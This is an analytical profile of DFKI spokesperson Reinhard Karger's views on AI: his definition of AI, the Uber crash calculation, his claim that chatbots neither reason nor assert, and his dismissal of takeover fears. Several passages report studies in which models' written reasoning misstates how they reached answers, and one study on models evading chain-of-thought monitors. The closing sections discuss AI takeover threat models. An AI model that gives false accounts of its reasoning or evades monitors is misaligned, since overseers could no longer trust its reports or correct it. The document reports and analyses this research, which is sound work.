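# Reinhard Karger on what AI can do, AI hype and fears of superintelligence

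## Who Reinhard Karger is and how he explained AI before ChatGPT

Reinhard Karger (born 1961) is a German linguist and for many years the corporate spokesperson of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). In interviews, lectures and newspaper essays, he explains to German audiences what artificial intelligence (AI) can and cannot do. His view, roughly, is that AI is a collection of tools, some of them astonishingly good, and that nobody should mistake them for thinking beings. He formed this view well before November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers in fluent prose, to a mass public.

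### Career and institute

Karger studied theoretical linguistics and philosophy in Wuppertal, worked as an assistant at the chair of computational linguistics at Saarland University, and joined DFKI in Saarbrücken in 1993. According to Medientage's conference profile *Reinhard Karger*, he became DFKI's spokesperson in 2011, was president of the German Society for Information and Knowledge from May 2014 to June 2017, and has been on DFKI's supervisory board since May 2022.

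According to Plank (2016), in *Im Bann der KI*, an Austrian magazine feature that includes an interview with Karger, he worked in the 1990s on Verbmobil, a project on the machine processing of spontaneous speech. He therefore did not come to AI as a press officer. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a dotmagazine interview first published in German by eco, the German internet industry association, Karger recalled the early work on speech translation. A machine had to recognise the spoken sentence, work out its meaning, translate it and pronounce the result. The first systems were slow, and speakers had to pause after every word. Karger singles out as a real achievement the point when recognisers could tell words from hesitations, so that an "Ah" in mid-sentence no longer appeared in the transcript. This background probably explains why so many of his examples come from speech.

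DFKI is a non-profit public-private partnership founded in 1988. According to *Wie KI sich in der Welt orientiert*, the August 2026 issue of its magazine, it is funded by public grants and development contracts from industry, and the federal research ministry, five German states and several technology companies have seats on its supervisory board. In the April 2019 lecture slides *Künstliche Intelligenz + Mensch*, Karger (2019) put the staff at 1,000 and the yearly research volume at 49 million euros, and described the financing as project business without basic funding. This means DFKI has to win funding project by project, without the guaranteed annual grant that a Max Planck institute receives. A profile that DFKI prepared for the 2019 Hannover trade fair lists Microsoft, Intel, SAP, Bosch and Volkswagen among its backers, along with the universities of Kaiserslautern, Bremen and Saarland.

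In 2017 Karger introduced his definition of AI as something "we say" at the institute. His newspaper essays appear under his own name, but with his DFKI title, and DFKI republishes them on its website. They are best read as the institute's general view in his own words, and they do not bind the researchers in its 29 departments. DFKI depends on projects, so it benefits from public interest in AI, especially in the kind of AI it builds. This calls for some caution when Karger recommends a direction for research. It is less of a reason to distrust his warnings about what AI cannot do, since someone who only wanted to promote the institute would have left them out.

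It is uncertain whether Karger still holds the post in December 2026. DFKI's *Press Contact* still listed him as corporate spokesman in May 2026, although DFKI (2025) had already named Andreas Schepers, head of communications in Berlin, as "Co-Corporate Spokesman" in its release about a new board chairman. Around June 2026, Schepers's name replaced Karger's on at least one page of DFKI's website. This is weak evidence that Karger has left, because DFKI seems to replace contact details on old pages routinely. In May 2021, Karger himself sent out the news that DFKI (2021) had a new chief financial officer, but by July 2025 the copy on DFKI's site listed Schepers as the contact, when Karger was certainly still in office.

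The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ), a leading German daily read by politicians and managers, has published a guest article by Karger at the start of three successive years: *Machine Intelligence and Human Uniqueness* (Karger, 2024), *Chatbots are not conversation partners* (Karger, 2025) and *The Brain is not the Benchmark* (Karger, 2026). He has also sat on the juries of several innovation prizes. The imprint of DFKI's March 2019 newsletter lists him among its editors (DFKI, 2019), so he had a hand in how DFKI presented itself. It is not known whether his work changed the minds of any politicians or managers.

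### AI as digitised knowledge skills

Karger's definition of AI has hardly changed in nine years. In 2017 he told dotmagazine that AI is "the digitization of the human capacity for knowledge". The 2019 slides use the German word *Wissensfähigkeiten*, which the English versions of his later essays translate as "knowledge skills". The same definition appears in the 2024 and 2026 articles.

The plural matters because Karger treats intelligence as many separate skills, not as one thing that a machine has or lacks. He lists things people can do because they know something, and asks of each whether a computer can do it too. Turning speech into text is one such skill. Grasping what the speaker meant is another, and in 2017 he called it a completely different task that needs different algorithms. The list also includes understanding a picture and getting out of somebody's way in public, and the 2024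 essay adds reading, writing and arithmetic. A computer that performs one of these tasks displays artificial intelligence in that respect, but this doesn't show that it can perform any of the others.

This definition is handy for a public speaker because it needs no theory of mind and turns a vague question (is the machine intelligent?) into several that can be tested. It is also imprecise. If arithmetic is a knowledge skill, then a pocket calculator is AI, which few people in the field would accept. The comparison with human skills also fits badly when machines do what no human could. In the same interview, Karger looks forward to programs that find patterns in more medical scans than any doctor could look at, which is only loosely a digitised human skill.

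A more serious problem with the definition is how it treats understanding. In 2017 speech comprehension was just another skill on the list, and machines were still poor at it. By 2026 Karger held that language models "can babble, but they cannot chat", since chatting requires understanding the situation and the other person. But the definition tests performance, so a program that answers well enough has the skill. If understanding is also required, the definition needs to say what must happen inside the machine. This gap mattered little before ChatGPT, because no program answered well enough to pass on performance alone.

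### Siri and the forecasts

Karger assessed Siri, the Apple voice assistant most listeners had on their phones, in 2016 and again in 2017, and reached the same verdict both times. It impressed him as a dictation system but not as a dialogue partner. He told Plank that the conversation never simply developed, because users had to work out beforehand what they could ask and in which words. In his view, Siri lacked everyday intelligence and knowledge of the world. A year later he said that people like the assistant at first, but stop using it after a few answers that miss the point. The verdict was fair for its time, and it applies the definition by rating one product high on one skill and low on a closely related one.

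He also made forecasts, with mixed results. In 2017 he said the next big step would be visual search. Someone with 20,000 photos on a phone would describe the one they wanted aloud, and the phone would find it without anyone having typed in a keyword. This came true. In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a neural network trained on pairs of pictures and captions. It represents images and sentences as points in the same mathematical space, so a program can find the picture nearest to a description. Apple and Google have since added search by description to their photo apps.

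Karger expected "dialog-based, factual conversations with digital assistants" in schools, for mathematics and the natural sciences as well as languages. Since 2023, pupils have been able to talk through an equation with a general chatbot or with a tutor built on one, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo. Whether these conversations are factual is more disputed. Karger himself is among the doubters, and he now denies that chatbots are conversation partners at all.

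In 2016 Karger imagined a driver chatting with the internet in the car. A pleasant voice tells the driver that *Der Spiegel* has something new on the story they are discussing and offers to read it aloud. He thought such assistants would provide excellent information service but would not be writing more beautiful love letters next. Nearly the opposite happened. ChatGPT could write a passable love letter on the day of its release, but it had no access to current news and often invented facts. Few people in 2016 expected fluency to come before reliability, which has been catching up since.

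Karger's forecast that aged worst, made almost in passing in dotmagazine, was that AI would continue as a series of specialised applications. He argued that the meaning of an action in its context has a complexity nobody can foresee, and that to cope with it a machine would need a surprisingly comprehensive understanding of the world, which machines did not yet have. These premises were sound in 2017, and the conclusion held for about five years. A single language model now translates, writes software, explains a photograph and works through a proof, and the "completely different" tasks of recognising speech and answering it can run in one network. Either such models have acquired something that functions as a broad understanding of the world, or broad competence needs less of it than he supposed. Where he has addressed the question, he leans towards the second explanation, writing in 2024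 that machine translation shows a high-performance language application does not always require explicit understanding. He had at least allowed for surprise, remarking as early as 2017 that more had happened than he personally expected.

### The lecture of 2019

The April 2019 slides, whose title translates as "AI plus human: together unbeatable!", set out the two distinctions on which Karger bases his explanation of AI for the general public.

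One distinction is between weak and strong AI. Weak AI, as Karger defines it there, concentrates on particular abilities and builds digital assistants that help people reach their own goals better, more easily or at a higher quality. Strong AI aims at something comprehensive and humanlike, eventually with machine consciousness, which he calls a homunculus. He labels strong AI "Hollywood" and weak AI a "billion-euro market", which makes it fairly clear that he thinks weak AI is the one worth an investor's time.

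The trouble with the pair is that it ties capability to consciousness. A machine might be able to do most of what people can do without being conscious, and the slide doesn't allow for that. Karger's other statements from these years are more careful on the point. In 2016 he told Plank that no law of nature rules out superintelligence (an intelligence far above the human level) or machine consciousness, though he was sceptical of both. *deep future* (Karger, 2020), his afterword to a science fiction anthology, flatly denies that machines can be conscious. Yet it allows that AI tools may become powerful in the way of a dream or a nightmare, and it ends by citing a principle from the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI, which advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future systems. Readers who remember only the homunculus will miss that Karger left open how capable machines could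 become, even as he ruled out their being conscious.

Karger also distinguishes pattern recognition, which he marks with a smiling face, from understanding in context, which he marks with a frowning one. Pattern recognition means sorting a new image, sound or text by its similarity to training examples. Karger illustrates it with object recognition and its typical errors, which are false negatives, where the system misses an object that is there, and false positives, where it reports one that is not. His other examples are machine translation and the analysis of speech for signs of cognitive disorders.

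In January 2018, newspapers reported that a program from the Chinese company Alibaba had beaten humans at a Stanford University reading test. One of Karger's slides shows the headlines beside a passage from the test about whether Martin Luther nailed his theses to the church door. In that version of the test, every answer was a stretch of words from the passage, so a program could do very well by finding the right stretch, without any information about who Luther was. The slide doesn't state this point, but it is probably why Karger included the passage. In the 2020 afterword, he explained the underlying problem more precisely. He wrote that the results of such systems do not follow from axioms, that nobody can prove them, and that in many cases the system cannot give its reasons in a form that a person could question.

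The longest example in the lecture is a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian on 18 March 2018. Karger quotes at length from the preliminary report that the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, issued that May. The car was travelling at 43 miles per hour when its sensors registered the woman, about six seconds before impact. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path for her each time. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard.

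To work out whether the car could still have stopped, Karger uses a German driving-school rule for emergency braking distance in metres: divide the speed in kilometres per hour by ten, square the result and halve it. For 69.23 km/h this gives 23.96 m. He then compares this with the distance the car covers in 1.3 seconds, but the slides wrongly convert 69.23 km/h to 21.63 metres per second. Dividing by 3.6 gives 19.23.

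| | On the slides | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 21.63 m/s | 19.23 m/s |
| Distance covered in 1.3 s | 28.1 m | 25.0 m |
| Emergency braking distance | 23.96 m | 23.96 m |
| Margin | 4.2 m | 1.0 m |

The error matters because the car would have stopped comfortably with four metres to spare, but not with one. At that speed, it travels a metre in a twentieth of a second, and brakes need longer than that to take full effect. With a braking delay of 0.2 seconds, the same rule gives a speed of about 24 km/h when the car reaches the pedestrian. She might well have survived that, since the car actually struck her at a much higher speed, 63 km/h. These figures use the speed at first detection, 43 miles per hour. At 39, the speed investigators give for the impact, the margin would be nearer three metres.

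It did so because nothing applied the brakes. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving, to reduce the risk of erratic behaviour, and relied on the human operator to step in. The system could not alert her. Video from inside the car shows her glancing down several times before the crash. She turned the wheel less than a second before the impact and braked only after it.

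Karger draws no lesson from this in his slides, so any lesson is an inference. The case partly fits his contrast. At that speed, the car covered about 115 metres in six seconds, nearly five times its braking distance, and for most of that time the software had not settled on what was ahead or which way it was moving. But the calculation he shows concerns the last 1.3 seconds, when the software had reached the right conclusion and could neither brake nor warn anyone. Better pattern recognition would not have fixed this, because the fault lay in how Uber's engineers had divided the work between the computer and the operator.

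## Why he says chatbots do not reason or make claims

Karger's definition of AI left open what must happen inside a machine for it to count as understanding anything. He answers that question in his two FAZ articles of January 2025 and January 2026, where he argues that chatbots cannot reason and do not assert anything, so nobody should treat them as conversation partners.

### The argument

In 1781, Immanuel Kant traced human knowledge to sensibility, through which we perceive things, and understanding, through which we bring what we perceive under concepts. He distinguished both from reason, the ability to draw conclusions from principles. Karger adopts this division in the 2026 article and adds that people experience reason as an inner dialogue. They use it to form hypotheses about nature, where they look for causes, and about culture, where they look for grounds. Gravity explains why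 an apple falls, but explaining why a week has seven days requires history rather than a law of nature.

Karger groups neural networks with perception and understanding. They mainly classify things, which he called pattern recognition in his 2019 lecture. Doctors also do this when they read a scan, and a fly does something similar when it classifies an approaching hand as a danger. Language models also generate text, but Karger doesn't think this makes them fundamentally different. He calls them "probabilistic pattern recognizers" that produce plausible sequences of words without access to reasons.

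In the 2025 article, Karger reaches the same conclusion by looking at cause and effect. David Hume derived the idea of causality from experience, and Kant thought the mind supplies it. Arthur Schopenhauer objected to both that animals could not hunt or fight without some instinctive grasp of causality. Karger follows Schopenhauer and argues that brains deal with causes by nature, while a chip does so only when it runs software that explicitly models the physical relationships. He concludes that a chip is not an electronic brain, and that it is not an electronic mind either because it cannot use language to reason.

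The two articles are not fully consistent here. In Kant's system, causality is one of the basic concepts of the understanding, so a machine comparable to the understanding ought to have it. Comparing a chip with a brain is also unfair, because neither a single transistor nor a single nerve cell grasps causes. It is more useful to compare a brain with a trained network, and experiments would have to show whether training can produce a model of causes that no programmer wrote.

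According to Karger, someone who makes an assertion expects others to agree and takes responsibility for it, intellectually and sometimes by contract. Listeners can ask for reasons and refuse to agree if they get none. This view draws on Jürgen Habermas's ideal of a discourse in which nobody dominates, everybody is truthful and only the better argument compels. When asked for its reasons, a chatbot generates more text, which a person could take for a reason. Karger therefore considers its output at best a supposition, something that may be correct, and sees a social danger in users mistaking it for an assertion. He also calls it disinformation when a chatbot displays the words "thinking process" while it prepares an answer, because in his view it is not thinking.

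Finally, Karger argues that a child becomes an "I" because others speak to it as a "you", drawing on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's description of a "nine-month revolution" in infancy. Habermas sees philosophy as moving from metaphysics to the study of the subject and then to language, and Karger wants AI research to make the same turn to language. If language brings about the self, a technology that treats language as strings of words leaves out its purpose.

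This step supports the conclusion least. How children acquire language is little evidence of whether something else could acquire it by another route. The hybrid system Karger recommends as a remedy, which leaves deduction to symbolic AI, would not go through childhood either. Karger also quotes Wilhelm von Humboldt's remark that language is the formative organ of thought. If anything, this supports the opposite conclusion, because a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing might pick up some of the structure of human thought along with the words.

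### Mechanism, accountability and reliability

Karger mixes claims about how language models work, whether anyone can hold them responsible for their statements, and whether their output is correct. He tends to move between these within a paragraph, as when he writes that the statements "may be accurate, but there is no guarantee or reliable inference". The three are independent. A pocket calculator cannot reason or take responsibility for its results, yet people rightly trust them. A swindler can reason well and make assertions that are false. Proving that chatbots only recognise patterns would therefore not show that their answers are unreliable, and a chatbot that was never wrong might still be in no position to promise anything.

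The claim about mechanism is the one that the results of 2026 put under most pressure.

### Two results in mathematics

In October 2026 two companies' AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each of the form "this or this or this", built from n variables that can be true or false. The task is to find out whether some setting of the variables satisfies every condition. Checking one setting is easy, but trying them all can take 2^n attempts. As Lance Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that this exponential growth is unavoidable, meaning that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs time 2^(cn).

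OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly 2^(n · log log n / √(log n)) steps, ignoring constants and a smaller factor. Because log log n grows more slowly than √(log n), the exponent eventually falls below cn for any positive constant c. The gain is theoretical, since with base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to one, the exponent is still half of n when n is 2^256, a 78-digit number. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. But the conjecture is false, and a computer has checked the proof.

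Anthropic (2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of its own version on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with "no human input". Staff then worked with Claude on the presentation.

The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero, which govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the standard statement, and that several independently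 written checkers accept it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check, which found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

That last detail matters because Karger, following Kant, takes reason to draw conclusions from principles, and his 2020 afterword complained that the results of learning systems do not follow from axioms. This result follows from three axioms, by steps anyone can have a machine check. Aaronson (2026) aimed his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, at people who hold that language models merely string words together. Karger's remark about babbling expresses a similar view.

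One reply in Karger's defence is that a person did the reasoning. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have produced the Riemann proof alone and that Alpöge steered the work for months. Alpöge's own account, summarised by MoveTheNeedle.news (2026) in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, partly supports this. He guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Riemann proof is therefore joint work, but the reply fails for 3-SAT, where no human contributed to the central idea.

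Lean, a proof checker, rejects faulty steps but does not propose good ones, so the language model had to supply them, and it could not have produced 17 million lines of valid proof by guessing blindly. In July 2025, half a year before Karger wrote that language models cannot reason conceptually, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary prose rather than in Lean.

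If pattern recognition includes finding new proofs of problems that defeated mathematicians for decades, the term no longer identifies anything that reason can do and machines cannot. Karger could still insist that all this is pattern recognition on a very large scale, and perhaps it is in some sense, but he would do better to narrow his claim. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, accepts that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Karger's examples of reason include questions of culture and custom, where no program can check the answer.

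### What goes on inside, and what appears on the screen

Karger argues that machines could be conversation partners only if they produced output "on the basis of reasons" and no longer on the basis of probabilities. But the same output can involve both. A language model ends each step by assigning probabilities to possible next words, which describes the form of its output but leaves open how it arrives at those probabilities. Someone who knows arithmetic will also very probably answer "56" when asked for seven times eight.

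Researchers can now look at part of what happens before the word appears. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model of the time. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. The answer therefore depended on the intermediate step. This is a modest inference that uses something that behaves like a concept. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, so it does not show that models generally work this way.

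Other evidence favours Karger, especially on causes. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' next positions well. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces involved. The law of gravity implied by its answers was not Newton's, and it changed with the sample of data. The network had learned the pattern of the orbits but not their cause, which is very close to what Karger says of all such systems. Together, the two studies suggest that training sometimes produces structured representations and sometimes only shortcuts, and that good predictions alone are not enough to tell which.

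Karger writes that the displayed "thinking process" serves to entertain the user, but he is wrong about its purpose. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word, and writing out intermediate steps lets it use them as input for later ones. OpenAI's o1, released four months before Karger's article and trained to work this way, solved 74 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 12 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-4o.

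Karger's suspicion that the text may not truthfully report how the answer came about has good support. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues found that their model added 36 and 59 by running two calculations side by side, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. This is almost exactly what Karger predicts, a plausible reason that played no part in producing the answer.

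People do this too. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The largest share, about 40 per cent, took the pair on the far right, yet shoppers explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. A model's written steps also seem to matter more as problems get harder. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models struggled to hide what they were doing when a task was too hard to solve without writing the steps down. "Disinformation" is therefore too strong a word for the displayed steps, though a user would be unwise to read them as a record of how the model reached its answer.

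Mathematicians have found a similar gap. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. People who read the written proof are therefore studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

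### Who answers for the output

Karger's point about assertion has held up much better than his claim about reasoning. Some of the best evidence for it comes from mathematics, where his claim about reasoning fares worst. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, lists as one of the discipline's values that specific authors take responsibility for the correctness of their results. In September, a group of mathematicians published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) after more than 600 colleagues had answered its survey. It restates the norm that authors should understand and verify their own arguments, and observes that AI now produces proofs for which nobody can do this. In such cases, the group wants the AI company to take responsibility for making sure people come to understand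 the proof, and to help pay for that work.

Neither document proposes that the AI system should be held responsible for anything. Claude's output has sometimes been consistent with this. Anthropic reports that, for an earlier result on the zeta function, Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them, which in Karger's terms labelled the output as a supposition.

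The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis became an assertion when the Lean and Mathlib communities vouched for it, writing that they had "full confidence" in a proof they had not understood. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts its length at 60,000 pages, after Alpöge admitted that an earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide with three AI systems, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. The communities can say which checks they ran, but they cannot yet explain why the theorem is true. Karger's account of assertion does not easily cover this case, because it requires reasons that the listener can follow. The 3-SAT result fits his account better, since Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within two days.

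Accountability does not guarantee correctness either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis. Masullo wrote it without AI and stood behind it, but Torres recounts that within about eight hours readers had reported problems they found with the help of AI models.

The law can hold a company responsible for a chatbot's words without deciding whether the chatbot means them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger, after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Karger is right that the chatbot cannot be liable, but a company that uses one to answer customers on its website may still be making assertions through it.

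A defender of Karger can switch to a claim about understanding that is easier to defend. In *KI und das Leben des Geistes*, a lecture in Hagen, the philosopher Feige (2026) argued that language models lack a relation to the world and, in an old phrase of the critics, "don't give a damn", meaning that nothing is at stake for a chatbot in being right. This may well be true, and no theorem could refute it. But a claim about caring no longer predicts what chatbots will be unable to do, and Karger plainly meant his argument to predict something. Duden's *Was macht KI mit unserer Sprache*, a German book on AI and language, warns against declaring that language models will never have a particular linguistic ability. Karger mostly avoids "never" and speaks of current systems, but he describes their limits as fundamental, and some of those limits have already moved.

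### The rule for users

Karger therefore concludes that people should use AI where they can judge the result themselves. Dictation is safe because you know what you said and can see at once whether the text matches. Machine translation is safe if you can assess the translation. Most people understand a foreign language better than they speak it, so a German who reads English well can have a German letter translated into English and check it. Translating from a language you can't read is riskier than it looks. Someone who knows no Japanese and has a Japanese contract translated into German can judge whether the German reads well but not whether a clause is missing. Karger accepts chatbots as teachers only for learners who already have the knowledge and want to refresh it.

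The rule works because checking is often easier than producing, and it requires no theory of reason. Mathematicians follow a version of it. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them to find what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically himself. He does not treat the models' agreement as conclusive.

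But Idrissi also has models explain mathematics that is unfamiliar to him, which Karger's rule for learners forbids, and here the rule is too strict. A student who does not yet know a proof can still learn from it by following it line by line, running the code or looking up the theorem in a textbook. The Riemann proof fits the rule even less well, since nobody could judge it by reading and people relied on programs to check it, though they still had to know what to check. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, written for the Xena blog eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard (2026) warned that AI-generated Lean code needs its own tests, including whether the formal statement matches what the author claims. Of the 722 papers OpenAI had released in October, about 45 per cent came with Lean code. Three of the others had already been retracted because of a sign error.

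## His case against AI hype and fears of machines with a will

Karger's advice to check every answer conflicts with what chatbot companies promise, and he blames the industry for the mismatch. In the January 2026 article, he contrasts the invitation to ask any question with the small-print instruction to check important information. People use chatbots to save effort, but checking the answers takes effort too.

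### Hype and the scaling hypothesis

In the same article, Karger complains that the industry, social media and the serious press all present AI as the "core competence for saving the world". Companies that report every quarter try to outdo one another, which leaves users and investors with unrealistic expectations. But he grants that the triumphalism of the new "Masters of the Universe" has some justification and that some applications are astonishingly good. In 2025 he had called his position "tool realism", which means judging AI like any other tool, by what it does reliably.

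He adds that AI, in its 70th year, is 55 years behind its own goals, but he doesn't say which goals he means. Some early forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. The prediction about the theorem came true in either 1996 or 2026, depending on how important a theorem must be to count.

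Karger mainly argues against the scaling hypothesis. In January 2025 he defined it as the assumption that performance will keep growing in proportion to data and computing power, so that only money is needed to get from today's systems to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Both FAZ articles cite the interim International AI Safety Report of May 2024, an expert review initiated by the British government. In the passage he uses, some experts expected further scaling to bring rapid progress, while others thought this would take research breakthroughs, because current systems still lacked common sense and flexible models of the world. Karger gives the sceptics' reason in both articles. By January 2026 the interim report was twenty months old, and the final version had been out for a year.

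"In proportion" overstates what researchers had measured. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, is roughly inversely proportional to the 0.05th power of the computing used in training. Each cut of about 11 per cent in the loss therefore takes ten times as much computing as the one before, and a thousandfold increase in computing cuts the loss by about 29 per cent.

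Kaplan is now chief science officer of Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes the loss curve of Anthropic's models, which falls over time. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, are around 2 × 10^25. That is at most a fivefold increase, which by the 2020 rule would lower the loss by only about 8 per cent. Better methods must explain most of the difference between these models and GPT-4. One such method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Kaplan's curve doesn't include its effect, because it covers only the earlier training on text.

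Karger was therefore right that scaling alone would not be enough. But he saw this as a reason to look for a different kind of AI, and most of the progress since then has come from refining the existing kind.

Progress has also sped up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is met when AI's contribution to research makes capabilities grow at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document American firms file before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded that it already had, after reading an investigation by METR, the evaluation organisation where she works. Karger would be right to read a share prospectus with suspicion, though a company is liable for false statements in one, and METR's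 researchers had investigated Anthropic from the inside.

Karger's colleague Andreas Dengel, a managing director at DFKI, is just as suspicious of such announcements. In *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, he responds to OpenAI head Sam Altman's remark that "we are now in the singularity", the point at which AI improves itself too fast for people to follow. Dengel notes that OpenAI is planning a stock market listing, and writes that an AI which independently builds ever more powerful AI is still far off. He is right that AI does not yet do this independently, since people still direct the research, but his claim that it is far off is hard to reconcile with METR's findings.

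### Machines without a will

Karger treats fear of AI as another way of overestimating it. In the 2024 article, he hopes that a clear account of what machines lack will free readers from both marketing promises and "visually stunning dystopia."

The 2020 afterword contains Karger's fullest list of what machines lack. He praises the anthology's writers for keeping to what science might allow, since nobody in their stories travels faster than light or telephones the dead. He excludes conscious machines on the same grounds. Machines cannot have consciousness, he writes, and adds "Punkt" (full stop). In his view, they also have no self, freedom, will, greed for power, goals or wishes of their own, or capacity to suffer. They have no rights either, only a duty to function. Programmers can simulate much of this, but he holds that a simulation only imitates the world of persons and adds no new persons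 to it.

He argues for all of this in the 2024 article, not in the afterword. He starts from qualia, the philosophers' word for what an experience feels like to the person who has it. He says machines have none, and nobody has a promising way to explain them in physical terms. Without desire or fear, a machine cannot form intentions or set itself goals. Machine morality makes no sense to him either, because he follows Sigmund Freud in seeing ethics as a restriction of the drives, and machines have no drives.

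Karger had made the point more cheerfully in 2017, when dotmagazine asked him whether AI was meant to replace people one day. He answered that AI is a machine and should stay that way, like a bicycle, which is "a quite fantastic machine". If you cycle to a café with your partner, he said, your partner joins you inside and the bicycle stays locked up outside. He said then only that nobody was giving machines instincts, feelings or a will "today or in the near future". Three years later he said "cannot", without explaining why. The comparison also leaves out what worries people about newer systems, which is that an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, is given a goal and works out how to reach it, whereas a cyclist steers all the way.

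Karger never sets out an argument against the fear of an AI takeover, but his remarks suggest one:

1. Machines have no will, no greed for power and no goals of their own.
2. Anything in a machine that looks like a will is a simulation.
3. Only something that wants power or survival would try to take control away from people.
4. Machines will therefore not try to take control, and the danger lies with the people who make and use them.

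The statements about will and simulation are Karger's own. He also says in 2024 that ethical questions about AI are for developers, providers, users and regulators. But he does not write that a takeover would require a machine that wants something, or that machines will therefore never attempt one. Both claims are inferred from his dismissal of dystopia, and the first is the doubtful one. Calling a machine's will a simulation does not make that claim less doubtful, because a chess program that only simulates the wish to win can still take its opponent's queen.

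It is also unclear how the list fits with the Asilomar principle that closes the afterword, which is against strong assumptions about AI's upper limits. There is no conflict if the list is about experience and the principle is about capability, since a machine might be able to do almost anything and feel nothing. But goals can belong to either. If having a goal means feeling a desire, a machine without feelings has none. But it could also mean steering towards a result and trying another way when blocked, which is a capability, and denying that to all future machines is a strong assumption about AI's limits. In 2024 Karger went further and wrote that the lack of feeling has consequences for the upper limit of what machines can achieve in principle, which is hard to reconcile with the principle he had endorsed. He also cites only that principle, the nineteenth, and not the twenty-first, which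 calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks from AI.

### Goals without desire

The best-known arguments for taking the risk of an AI takeover seriously do not assume that machines want anything. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made such an argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell presented it to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019).

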